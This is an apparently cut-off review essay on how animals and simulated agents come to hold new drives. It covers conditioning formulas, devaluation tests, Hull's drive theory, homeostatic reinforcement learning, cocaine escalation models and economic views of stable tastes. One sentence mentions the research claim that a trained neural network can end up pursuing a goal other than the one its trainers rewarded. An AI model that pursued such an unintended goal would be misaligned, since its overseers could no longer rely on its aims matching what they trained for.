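# How Agents Acquire New Preferences and Drives Through Learning

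## What drives, preferences and reward functions are

Animals, people and some artificial agents come to want things that they did not want before. Adults will work all week for money, which they had no use for as toddlers. A laboratory rat at first takes little notice of a light in its cage, but once the light has come on before food often enough, the rat will press a lever that only turns on the light. Psychologists have studied such changes since Ivan Pavlov and Edward Thorndike began experimenting on animals around the turn of the twentieth century. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the psychologists' rules of learning into algorithms for machines, so the question of where wants come from now applies to machines too. That question remains unsettled. The rat may want something new, or it may still want only food and have learned a new sign of it.

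Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because writers use "drive" and "reward" in several senses. Most of the definitions below use the example of a rat that sees a light and then gets sugar.

### Drives and incentives

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or fear, that moves an agent to act until the state changes. Nobody observes a drive directly. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, call it a hypothetical construct that accounts for the rise in performance when motivation rises. Hunger, for example, explains why a rat that has missed its meals works harder for sugar. Oxford University Press' *Glossary* for a textbook on learning limits the term to motivation that arises from biological needs, such as food or water. This report also counts fear as a drive, because fear shows most plainly how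 a drive can attach to something new. If a tone sounds just before a mild shock to a rat's feet, the tone will arouse fear after one or two pairings, according to Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, an open textbook chapter. The rat could already feel fear, but now the tone triggers it. This fear of the tone is an acquired drive, a motivating state that has gained a new trigger through learning.

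An incentive is an outcome that attracts or repels an agent. Sugar is an incentive, and hunger, which is a drive, makes it more attractive to a rat. An incentive is innate if evolution made it attractive or repellent, and acquired if learning did. The value of an innate incentive can still change. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) counts addictive drugs among the innate rewards, although repeated use can greatly alter how much a person values them.

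### Reward functions, ends and means

A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is in itself. Rigoli calls an outcome with a positive number a reward, one with a negative number a punishment, and one with zero neutral. In his example, chocolate might have the number 10 and the fridge 0. A person who wants chocolate still opens the fridge because she believes that doing so produces chocolate with a probability of 0.9. Opening the fridge is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her, and all of that value comes from the chocolate.

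Here the chocolate is an end because the person wants it for itself, and the fridge is a means because she wants it only for what it leads to. Something can be both, as when someone likes having money and also likes what it buys. Reward differs from value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a situation or action, including later reward. Opening the fridge, for example, has a reward of 0 but a value of 9. For the rat, let sugar have a reward of 10 and the light a starting reward of 0. Much of the argument is about whether the light's reward stays at 0.

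A preference is a ranking of outcomes. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first when it could have either. Of the three terms, "preference" assumes the least about why an agent chooses. A rat might choose light over darkness because it likes the light or because it expects sugar, and an observer would see the same choice in both cases. Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, defines a prior preference as the probability distribution over outcomes that an agent acts to bring about.

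"Reward function" has two meanings that are easily confused. Rigoli uses it for the set of numbers that an agent consults when deciding what to do. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, it usually means the source of the training signal. The programmer's code scores each outcome, and the score changes the agent. Such an agent can learn from the scores without representing them when it acts. Burton and Balleine make a related distinction in animals between reward, which strengthens the association of an action with its outcome, and reinforcement, which strengthens the association of a stimulus with a response.

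### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

After Pavlov repeatedly rang a bell before feeding a dog, the dog salivated at the bell. In Pavlovian learning, also known as classical conditioning, an agent learns to associate a neutral stimulus with one that already matters to it. The food is the unconditioned stimulus and the bell is the conditioned stimulus, or cue. The rat with its light and sugar learns in the same way, since the sugar follows the light whatever the rat does. The cue brings out the response directly, whether or not the response helps to obtain the reward, which *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) treats as the defining feature. Besides causing salivation, a cue for food triggers the secretion of gastric acid and insulin, draws the animal closer, and can make a full animal eat more, as Noba notes.

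In instrumental learning, an agent learns the consequences of its own actions. If pressing a lever brings a rat sugar, the rat presses more often. Thorndike's law of effect is the general principle that animals tend to repeat actions that have satisfying consequences and drop actions that have unpleasant ones. Many experiments on acquired wants use Pavlovian training first and instrumental learning second. Experimenters pair the light with sugar, then give the rat a lever that turns on the light. If the rat works to turn on the light, the light has become a conditioned reinforcer.

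In extinction, the experimenter repeatedly presents the light without sugar, or lets the lever produce nothing, and the response fades. The word refers to both the procedure and the result. A response can fade without the animal forgetting what it learned. Rigoli cites experiments in which an extinguished response came back when the animal met the cue in a different chamber, or after time had passed with no other change. Experimenters also test animals "in extinction", which means that they withhold the reward during the test so that the animal cannot learn anything new about it.

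### How the light gains value

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard formula for Pavlovian learning in 1972. In its simplest form it reads

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R − V(t)).

V(t) is the value of the light on trial t, and R is the reward that follows. The prediction error, R − V(t), is how far the reward exceeded or fell short of what the rat expected after seeing the light. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the rat corrects on each trial. In an example with α = 0.2 and R = 10, the light's value starts at 0 and the sugar stops after three pairings.

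| Trial | Value of the light before | What follows | Prediction error | Value of the light after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | sugar (10) | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | sugar (10) | 8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | sugar (10) | 6.4 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 4.88 | nothing (0) | −4.88 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 3.90 | nothing (0) | −3.90 | 3.12 |

The steps shrink as the light becomes a better predictor. If the sugar had continued, the value would have reached 9.88 after twenty pairings and then barely changed.

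*How common is a common error term?* gives the full formula, which subtracts the summed value of all the cues present. Some of the formula's best results come from that sum. Suppose the light already has a value of 10 and a tone now sounds along with it. The rat already expects the sugar, so the error is 0 and it learns nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin found this effect, known as blocking, in rats. The formula also makes a stranger prediction. If two cues have each reached 10 separately, together they predict 20. When they appear together and only 10 arrives, both should lose value even though the rat gets sugar. Rescorla found that responding to each cue did fall after such trials, according to *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015).

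Gershman also lists findings that don't fit the formula. Showing an animal the light alone before training slows later learning, but the formula predicts no effect because there is no error to learn from. The formula also treats each trial as a single moment, so it cannot explain how a tone gains value by coming before the light. Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning extends the formula to sequences of events. It replaces R with the current reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so the tone can gain value from the light even on a trial without sugar.

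Some evidence suggests that brains compute a quantity of this sort. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80 percent of the midbrain dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Many experiments have since replicated the pattern. But in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe findings that do not fit the theory, including that dopamine supports learning where no reward is involved. They expect researchers either to revise the theory heavily or to abandon it.

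### Planning and caching

The formula assigns the light a value but doesn't specify how an agent uses it. An agent can use what it has learned in at least two ways, which Daw, Niv and Dayan compared in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). A planner, called model-based in AI, works through the consequences of each action step by step and evaluates how good the final outcome is at present. The other kind of learner, called model-free, uses a cached value, which is a stored estimate of how good a stimulus or an action is, without recalling what the stimulus or action leads to.

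Planning ahead takes time and memory, and errors accumulate as the chain of steps grows longer. A cached value is available immediately but goes out of date. If sugar became worthless to a rat overnight, a rat that plans would see the light, think of sugar, and not respond. A rat with a cached value of 9.88 for the light would keep acting on that value until new experience lowered it.

### Devaluation

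The most useful test in the field relies on that difference. The experimenter trains an animal to work for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and then checks whether the animal keeps working in extinction, when no reward is delivered. The animal stops if it was acting on the outcome's current value and continues if something else was driving it. Daw and colleagues summarise experiments in which rats pressed much less for a devalued food after moderate training, but kept pressing after long training with one lever and one food.

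The fact that an animal keeps pressing a lever does not alone prove that it has a new goal. The pressing may have become a habit, which is psychologists' term for automatic behavior that doesn't depend on a goal.

One way to devalue a food reward is to let the animal eat its fill of it. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, mice had an hour of free access to either the pellets they had worked for or ordinary grain, then five minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. The next day, each mouse got the other food before the lever test. The grain is a control because it fills the mouse without devaluing the pellets in particular.

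The other common way is to pair a food with sickness. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* trained rats with two foods, then gave each rat 15 minutes with one food on one day and with the other on the next, for five two-day cycles. One food was paired with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the other with an injection of harmless saline.

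Devaluing a food by satiety and devaluing it by sickness are probably not interchangeable, though researchers often treat them as if they were. Satiety wears off, while an aversion from sickness is close to permanent. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* points out that the methods also place different demands on the animal. A sated rat takes the test right after eating its fill, but the poisoned rats in that study took it days later and in another place, so they had to infer what the food was now worth. The results can differ too. A cue for a particular food normally makes a rat work harder for that food. According to *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, the cue keeps this effect after sickness has devalued the food but loses much or all of it after satiety. When two devaluation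 experiments give different results, the devaluation method is one of the first things to check.

### Four things that "acquiring a new drive" can mean

1. A new means gains value. The rat learns that the light leads to sugar, and the light matters to it only as long as sugar does. Theories on which the basic drives are fixed and learning only finds ways to satisfy them, Clark Hull's among them, assert this.

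2. An outcome becomes good in itself. The light's own number rises above 0, and the rat would seek the light even if sugar no longer mattered. Rigoli asserts this of conditioning and of imitation, and it is what he means by learning a reward function. Active inference comes close to it when its proponents derive an agent's prior preferences from the agent's own history. So do researchers who argue that a neural network can come out of training with a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

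3. The link between a bodily state and an outcome's value changes. A rat that has only ever eaten a food when hungry may not know what the food is worth to it when full. Burton and Balleine report that such rats do not at once press less for the food after a large meal, and adjust only when they have eaten it in the new state. This is incentive learning, and it belongs to the view that even hunger and thirst must learn their objects.

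4. The reward function that does the teaching changes. In the formula above, R itself moves, and every value the agent learns afterwards moves with it. Work on artificial agents whose reward functions are themselves products of learning or simulated evolution asserts this.

These possibilities are harder to separate in experiments than in definitions. Devaluation can distinguish a means from an end, but a change in the teaching signal is harder to detect because a cue with a cached value can already reinforce behavior. Under temporal-difference learning, a lever press that turns on the light gains value from the light even while the light's own reward is 0. Extinction can help somewhat. Over a long run of trials without sugar, the light's value should sink toward 0 if its own reward is still 0, but settle at 5 if that reward has risen to 5. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually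 lose their effect when no innate reward accompanies them, which is evidence against a lasting change in R, at least for simple cues such as lights and tones.

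## The view that drives are fixed and learning only finds means

A conditioned reinforcer, such as a light paired with food, loses its effect once the food stops, as one would expect if the light never became good in itself. The American psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of behaviour on that idea in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). On this view, evolution determines what an animal needs, and experience only teaches it how to meet those needs. People work for money, for example, because money has led to food, warmth and safety. Hull's school did recognise learned drives, such as fear of a tone that comes before a shock, but derived all of them from innate ones. The best current version of the view is mathematical and corrects several of Hull's mistakes, but it has difficulty explaining addiction.

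### Hull's single drive

Hull thought that two quantities determine how strongly an animal responds. Habit strength is how firmly the animal has connected a stimulus with a response, such as the sight of a lever with pressing it. Drive is the sum of the animal's unmet needs. Hull multiplied the two:

reaction potential = habit strength × drive.

In arbitrary units, a rat with a habit strength of 0.5 and a drive of 60 has a reaction potential of 30. A well-trained rat with no drive does not respond, and neither does a starving rat that has learned nothing. Learning affects only habit strength. If drive falls just after a response, the connection between stimulus and response grows stronger. The rat need not expect food when it presses, because earlier food has already strengthened the habit.

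Hull claimed that there is only one drive. In his view, hunger, thirst and pain all feed it, and it energises whatever habits the animal has. Burton and Balleine explain that, if so, thirst should be able to sustain a response that an animal learned when hungry (substitution), and adding thirst to hunger should strengthen the response (summation). Early experiments found both effects, and even a mild shock to the feet could substitute for hunger. Beyond a certain point, however, both effects broke down.

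Even the early successes of the single-pool view are weaker than they look. Thirsty rats eat less dry food, so depriving a rat of water also makes it hungry, and it may keep responding because it still wants food. A single pool of drive also cannot explain why a thirsty rat heads for water. Hull answered that each need produces its own internal stimulus, to which separate habits can attach, but then much of the explanation again depends on separate drives.

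Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* how psychologists largely replaced drives with incentives. One problem for drive theory was that rats will work for brain stimulation that also makes them eat. Still, the claim that evolution fixes an animal's needs doesn't depend on there being only one drive.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, kept the fixed needs and dropped the single pool. They describe the body as a list of levels, such as glucose, water and temperature. Each level has a set point, the value at which the body works best. Drive is the body's distance from its set points, and reward is the fall in that distance:

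D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's present state, hᵢ is the level of one variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and K is what an outcome adds. The constants n and m set the shape of the curve. With n = 2, m = 1 and a single need, drive is the squared distance from the set point. Let the set point be 10 and let a piece of food add 2 units.

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
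|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food gives a reward of 20 to a very hungry animal and 4 to a nearly sated one, and it is a punishment for a full one. The rule is the same in every row. The animal always wants only to be at 10, though someone who saw it gorge in the morning and refuse food at noon might conclude that its preferences had changed.

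Risk aversion follows from the same curve. At level 4, a sure 2 units earns 20. A coin toss between 4 units and nothing gives the same amount of food on average, but 4 units earns only 32 (from 36 to 4), so the toss is worth 16 on average.

When there are several needs, m also matters. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes one need reduce the value of satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the rewards are the same as in the table when hunger is the only need. At food level 4, the food gives a reward of 20 if the animal has enough water, but only about 11.5 if the animal is also 6 units short of water. Hull's single pool implied the opposite, that thirst would strengthen a response for food. Keramati and Gutkin cite supporting evidence, including findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Their theory therefore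 fits the failed tests of summation better than Hull's does, but it does not explain the early cases where summation succeeded.

Their main mathematical result is that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable come to the same thing. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive moments, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Total discounted reward is then

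Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping its later drive as low as possible. Without discounting (γ = 1), total reward would depend only on where the path starts and ends, so a route that nearly killed the animal would be as good as a safe one that ended in the same place. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount future rewards.

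Other researchers have since derived the same reward in different ways. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives it as the general way to turn a set-point objective into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, connect it to reward shaping, a technique for speeding up learning with extra reward.

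### What learning does if the drives stay fixed

Critics objected that Hull could not explain why a light or a banknote attracts anyone, since neither reduces a drive. The modern theory explains the attraction through ordinary reinforcement learning. The fall in drive is the reward, and temporal-difference learning passes value back to the light or banknote that predicts it.

A second objection was that animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent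 learns to do the same, because warming up at the cue keeps its body closer to the set point over the following 24 hours.

The set point stays fixed in that simulation. Allostasis, a rival theory, holds that the body shifts its set points to prepare for expected demands. An experiment might distinguish the two theories by testing whether an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. Keramati and Gutkin predict that it can, whereas they read allostasis as allowing only reflexes such as shivering.

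The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that animals do not find food delivered straight into a vein rewarding, even though it reduces their need for food. In an experiment on thirst, birds first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, and those birds pecked more slowly as their thirst eased. Yet in related tests, the total amount of water determined when the birds stopped, whichever way it reached the stomach.

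Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal calculates reward by estimating, from taste and smell, what food or water will do for its body. Either evolution or learning could have set these estimates. A food can therefore become more attractive because the animal has learned what it contains, with no change in the drive. They explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, by proposing that animals overestimate what it will do for the body. But experience should correct an overestimate, so a lasting taste for saccharin suggests that the estimate is at least partly innate.

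### Cocaine and the moving set point

Cocaine is a hard case because users seem to acquire a need that nobody is born with. Keramati, Durand and colleagues applied the theory to rats that press a lever for infusions in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017). Rats with one hour of access a day keep their intake low and steady. In the experiments behind the model, rats with six hours increased their intake from day to day until it was 200 percent above that of the one-hour rats.

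In the model, cocaine raises an internal variable, which Keramati and colleagues tentatively link to the effects of dopamine in the striatum. A rat below its set point for this variable finds an infusion rewarding in the usual way. But each infusion also raises the set point a little, and it sinks back during time away from the drug. The 23 hours after a one-hour session are enough to undo the rise, but the 18 hours after a six-hour session are not, so the set point climbs and the rat needs more cocaine to reach it. The body also clears more of the drug per hour at high concentrations, so the rat must take even more. In the simulations, the rise and the recovery balance at about three hours of access a day.

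Keramati and colleagues tested one prediction on 21 rats. Each rat received 1 mg of cocaine per infusion for an hour and 0.125 mg per infusion for the next hour, with no signal of the change. Older models, in which a rat presses as soon as the drug level falls below the set point, imply that the rats would simply switch to a faster steady rate. In the new model, the drug level hovers around the set point, so after the cut the rats should fall short and press in a burst to catch up. The first two gaps between infusions after the cut were shorter than the gaps between the tenth and twentieth. This is good evidence that rats regulate their cocaine level around a target, but not that the target moves, since a fixed set point would produce the same burst.

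Brain stimulation experiments provide better evidence for a lasting change. A rat's reward threshold is the weakest stimulation that it will work for. According to *The dark side of emotion*, thresholds rose in rats with six hours of access to cocaine but not in rats with one hour, and they rose before cocaine intake increased. A higher threshold indicates a less responsive reward system, which is consistent with a raised set point but also with other explanations.

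The main rival theory, incentive sensitisation, holds that drug cues become increasingly attractive. Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) found evidence for it in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*. In their 37 rats, activity around the lever's location before each session predicted later cocaine intake, but tolerance to the drug's effect on movement did not. They accept that a shifting set point may also contribute, and measuring movement tests that possibility only indirectly.

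The set-point account does not easily explain why animals start taking drugs. If a rat is already at its set point, its first infusion overshoots and should be punishing. Yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages leave the animals understimulated, and they cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats in a large, enriched colony drank much less morphine than rats housed alone. They also concede that nobody can yet measure the supposed deficit except by how much drug the animal takes. This weakens the theory, because part of its appeal was that it defined reward by something other than what animals seek.

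Whether a drive with a movable set point counts as fixed depends on what is supposed to stay the same. Suppose reward is the reduction in squared distance from the set point. With a set point of 10, an animal at level 8 gets a reward of 4 from gaining 2 units. If the set point rises to 14, the same gain from the same level gives a reward of 20, because the squared distance falls from 36 to 16. The reward function has therefore changed, since the same outcome in the same body now produces a different reward.

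A defender can reply that the rule by which cocaine moves the set point is itself innate and fixed, but almost any change of preference can be described as a fixed rule acting on a changeable quantity. If that is enough to count as a fixed drive, the view no longer rules anything out. A better defence is that the shift may not be learning, since in the model the set point rises with the dose and the rat need not associate or predict anything. If the model is right, experience can alter a drive, which refutes the strict claim that drives stay fixed for life but not the narrower claim that learning does not alter them.

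### Agents with homeostatic rewards

Simulated agents allow a cleaner test, because the designer knows exactly which drives they started with. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network, to test whether such agents would learn to help each other. In one task, an agent could fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and either eat it or carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. Each agent's drive was the squared distance of its energy from a set point, and the episode ended if either agent's energy went too far out of range.

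Some agents received information about their partner's state but had only their own drive to reduce, so knowing that the partner was hungry did not make feeding it worthwhile. Others had a drive that added half of the partner's to their own. When agents had to infer the partner's energy from its outward expressions, pairs with the first kind of agent lasted about 350 steps, while pairs with the second kind lasted roughly 2,100 to 2,800 once the agents had learned to read the expressions.

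The fixed-drive view predicts this result. The agents learned how to help, but the partner's welfare mattered to them only because Yoshida and Man had written it into the drive. The result was nearly guaranteed, since handing over food did nothing for the giver's own energy. It illustrates the theory well but is weak evidence that animals work the same way.

A newer simulation, which uses active inference rather than deep reinforcement learning, shows how much behaviour can change while preferences stay the same. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) built a forager for a grid of 36 squares with food and water. They gave it fixed preferences for being fed, watered and able to breathe, along with knowledge of how its body worked, but it had to learn what its sensations and surroundings meant.

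The forager could sense its bodily needs only imprecisely. Across 11 layouts, a version that spread its limited precision evenly among its needs survived 19.9 percent of trials, while one that always sensed its most urgent need more precisely survived 41.4 percent. A third version, which sensed its least urgent need more precisely, did worse than either. All three had the same preferences, although an observer might think they wanted different things.

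### Stable tastes in economics

Economists have had a similar debate about consumers. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by prices and incomes. They meant this partly as a rule of method, because an economist who can attribute any surprising behaviour to a change of taste hasn't explained much.

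The hardest case for Stigler and Becker was the person who listens to more music the more she has heard. They answered that she wants the appreciation of music, which she produces from her own time and skill. Her skill, a form of "consumption capital", grows with listening. Suppose an hour of music gives a novice 1 unit of appreciation and an experienced listener 3. The experienced listener needs a third as much time for each unit, so she may well spend more hours listening, even though she values each unit as she always did.

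Stigler and Becker treated heroin as the reverse case. Past use reduces the user's capital, so each dose produces less euphoria. A user who insists on about the same euphoria will then take more heroin. The cocaine model of Keramati and colleagues also explains rising intake by something that past use has changed. In their model the goal itself changes, whereas Stigler and Becker keep the goal fixed and make it harder to reach.

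Samuel Bowles, another economist, argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that tastes are not stable, because markets, workplaces and schools shape what people want as well as what they can afford. He drew on the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work valued self-direction more, including in their children. If Bowles is right, economists who assume fixed preferences will mispredict the effects of a new policy and have trouble judging it, because the policy may change what people want.

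Both views are hard to test. Independent-minded people may seek out independent jobs, so Kohn's correlation does not by itself show which came first. Consumption capital can fit nearly any change in behaviour unless someone measures it separately from the behaviour. That seems possible for music, since a listener's ability to recognise themes or follow a fugue can be tested. It is much less clear what stock of capital would explain why a parent values obedience over independence.

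### What the view gains and what it must explain away

The fixed-drive view is parsimonious because it explains many apparent changes of preference with one rule, a changing body and a set of learned predictions. These include cases where an animal wants a food at one time and rejects it at another. Before concluding that an animal has acquired a new end, researchers should rule out changes in its bodily state and in its beliefs about the outcome.

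The view also explains how evolution could still shape the behaviour of animals that learn. An animal's need for water hardly changes over a thousand generations, but the location of the water may change in a week, so it makes sense to inherit the need and learn the location. An animal that could learn to be content while dehydrated would leave few descendants. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the constants n and m as quantities that evolution tunes, and other researchers have evolved reward functions in simulation.

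A fixed drive can also keep an inexperienced learner out of danger. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point without knowing which actions were good. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed more than 61 units away, because each step further out brought immediate punishment.

Overeating is harder to explain this way. To account for animals that keep eating very tasty food after they are full, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for such food, regardless of the animal's need. The simulated agent then settles above its set point, as they intended. But with T added, reward is no longer just a fall in drive, and the proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable no longer applies. In the revised theory, some things are in effect rewarding for reasons other than need.

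Defenders can also add to the list of innate needs. Yoshida and colleagues point to recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and thirst, track social contact in much the same way, so an innate need for company would be a reasonable addition. They also mention a proposal that people set themselves financial goals, which act as set points. This proposal goes much further, because nobody inherits a savings target. If someone can adopt one and then feel any shortfall as a deficit, the equations still describe her behaviour, but she has acquired a new drive. To avoid that conclusion, a defender has to show that this person would stop caring about the target if money could no longer buy anything.

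## The view that conditioning and imitation create new ends

Some people go on wanting money they have no use for. Gordon Allport, an American personality psychologist, gave the example in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) of a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and grew more miserly after the need had passed. He thought that adult motives in general start as means of satisfying some earlier need and become ends that no longer depend on it. If he was right, learning creates new ends as well as new ways to get food and safety.

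Psychologists have since looked for new ends in rats that flee a harmless box, rats that eat when they are full, and children who work for plastic discs. The evidence that learning creates new ends is fairly good for simple cues such as lights and tones, but much weaker for the human motives that interested Allport.

### Functional autonomy

Allport called a motive functionally autonomous when it no longer depends on the motive it grew out of. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and develops a lifelong interest in the subject. A mother looks after an unwanted baby for fear of what the neighbours will say, comes to love the child, and stands by it decades later even though it has brought her only expense and disgrace.

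In each story the original reason has gone, but another may have replaced it. The banker no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he may miss the company or the excitement, and a defender of fixed drives could count the desire for either as innate. The mother may have an innate attachment to her child that was slow to develop.

Allport's evidence from animals has a different weakness, which is that the behaviour outlived its purpose but may have been mere habit rather than a new end. In one experiment he cites, Willard Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears twice, four days apart. The rats began cleaning their ears more often than untreated rats. A month after the start they were still doing it a great deal, although Olson could find no irritation under the microscope. In another experiment, rats kept taking a long path to food for a time after they had learned a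 shorter one.

The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice turned means into ends, people would be most drawn to the skills they practise most. Yet people rarely walk or get dressed just for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while it is imperfect. A learner wants to drive, but once she can drive well, she does it to get somewhere. He argued that art, science and love are never finished, so interest in them can last a lifetime.

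The reply answers McDougall but weakens the case that learning creates new ends. If unfinished work keeps a scientist going, a single innate wish to complete or master things might explain her devotion, along with the painter's and the learner driver's. Learning would then have determined only what she tries to master.

### Miller's acquired fear

In 1948 Neal Miller, who worked in Hull's tradition, published the standard demonstration of an acquired drive. He gave rats electric shocks in a white compartment and let them escape through an open door into a black one. Then he turned off the shock and closed the door, which a rat could now open only by turning a small wheel. *Test for a learned drinking response* (West, 1975) reports that half of the rats learned to turn the wheel, while the others froze or crouched. When Miller changed the mechanism so that only a bar opened the door, the rats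 stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar.

The rats had no shock to escape while they learned these responses, so something else must have motivated them. Miller concluded that the white compartment aroused fear, and that turning the wheel was rewarding because it reduced the fear. Later experiments by Judson Brown and others supported his conclusion, although West notes that researchers assumed that fear fell but did not measure it.

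The rats' fear of white may not have been entirely learned, since rats may be inclined from the start to treat white places as dangerous and dark ones as safe. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* compared rats that escaped from white to black with rats that escaped from black to white. After the shocks stopped, the rats escaping from white ran sooner and took nearly twice as many trials to stop running.

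Hull's followers could accept Miller's result even if learning produced all of the rats' fear, because Miller had only given an innate drive a new trigger. He had not shown that the rats wanted anything except to stop being afraid.

### Attempts to condition hunger

A box that can come to arouse fear might also come to arouse hunger. In 1953 James Calvin and colleagues put rats in a striped box for 30 minutes a day over 24 days. One group went in after 22 hours without food and the other after one hour, and neither was fed there. Both groups were later given food in the box after about 12 hours without it, and the rats that had been hungrier there during the earlier sessions ate more. Two other teams repeated the experiment and did not find the effect, according to Kendig and Corbit in *Cue-potentiated feeding in rodents*.

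Miller had no more success when he and Arlo Myers repeated his fear experiment with hunger. They trained hungry rats to run from a white compartment to a black one for food, giving different groups 0, 10, 30 or 70 trials. They then fed the rats fully, closed the door between the compartments and let them open it by pressing a bar. West reports that all the groups learned equally fast, including the rats that had never found food in the black compartment. Myers and Miller concluded that the rats opened the door to explore.

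Experiments on thirst gave more encouraging but ambiguous results. Martin Seligman and colleagues made rats suddenly thirsty by injecting them with strong salt solution and procaine, a local anaesthetic, and kept them in a distinctive cage for 45 minutes without water. After ten such days the rats drank more than usual in that cage. But rats that received procaine with ordinary saline also drank more, so distress may have been part of the cause. O. Hobart Mowrer had already suggested that rats in such experiments learn to fear being thirsty, in which case the acquired drive is fear again.

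West tried to separate fear from thirst. His rats drank more than usual with a cue that had accompanied the gradual growth of thirst, but not with one that had accompanied only severe thirst. Even with the first cue, they drank more at first and less later, and their total over two hours stayed the same.

In a 1970 review of the field, Richard Cravens and Edward Renner found little firm support for conditioned hunger or thirst. Another reviewer, Michael D'Amato, described himself as "leadened with despair". Harvey Weingarten later argued that Calvin's reasoning had been wrong from the start, because an animal that has been hungry in a box without food has had no chance to eat there. He saw no more reason to expect the box to prompt eating than mating.

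Weingarten got much clearer results in 1983 by pairing a cue with food instead of with hunger. *Harvey P. Weingarten and Cue-Potentiated Feeding* (Perszyk and Small, 2023) describes the procedure. Six times a day for 11 days, hungry rats saw a light and heard a buzzer for four and a half minutes, and received evaporated milk during the last 30 seconds. A pure tone sounded between meals and was never paired with milk. For the next 21 days the rats could drink the same milk freely from a bottle, so they had no reason to be hungry. They still went to the food cup within about five seconds of the light and buzzer and drank, but they didn't do this after the tone.

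In a second experiment, one cued meal supplied about 20 percent of a rat's daily energy. The rats then ate less at other times, so their total intake was the same as on days without the cue. The cue controlled when they ate, but some process that tracked energy still controlled how much, as a theory of fixed needs would predict.

The cue does not seem to arouse general hunger either, which would make an animal readier to eat almost anything. Petrovich et al. (2006) found that being in a place where they had eaten before could also make full rats eat more, but concluded that the place produced something closer to a craving for a particular food. Kendig and Corbit describe related experiments in which rats in such a place ate more of the pellets they had found there, but not more of unfamiliar pellets or their usual chow.

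A recent experiment suggests why Weingarten succeeded where Calvin had failed. Reed and colleagues (2023) used light to silence hunger-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus of hungry mice while the mice were in a particular place. The mice later ate more in that place when they were full, even if they had never found food there. A place apparently comes to prompt eating when hunger is relieved there, whereas Calvin had paired his box with hunger itself.

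### Harlow's objection

Harry Harlow, who studied learning in monkeys, doubted that learned drives could explain human motives. He objected in 1953 that these drives fade quickly once the food or shock stops, whereas people pursue a career or a religion for decades. He thought unlearned curiosity was a better starting point, because his monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward.

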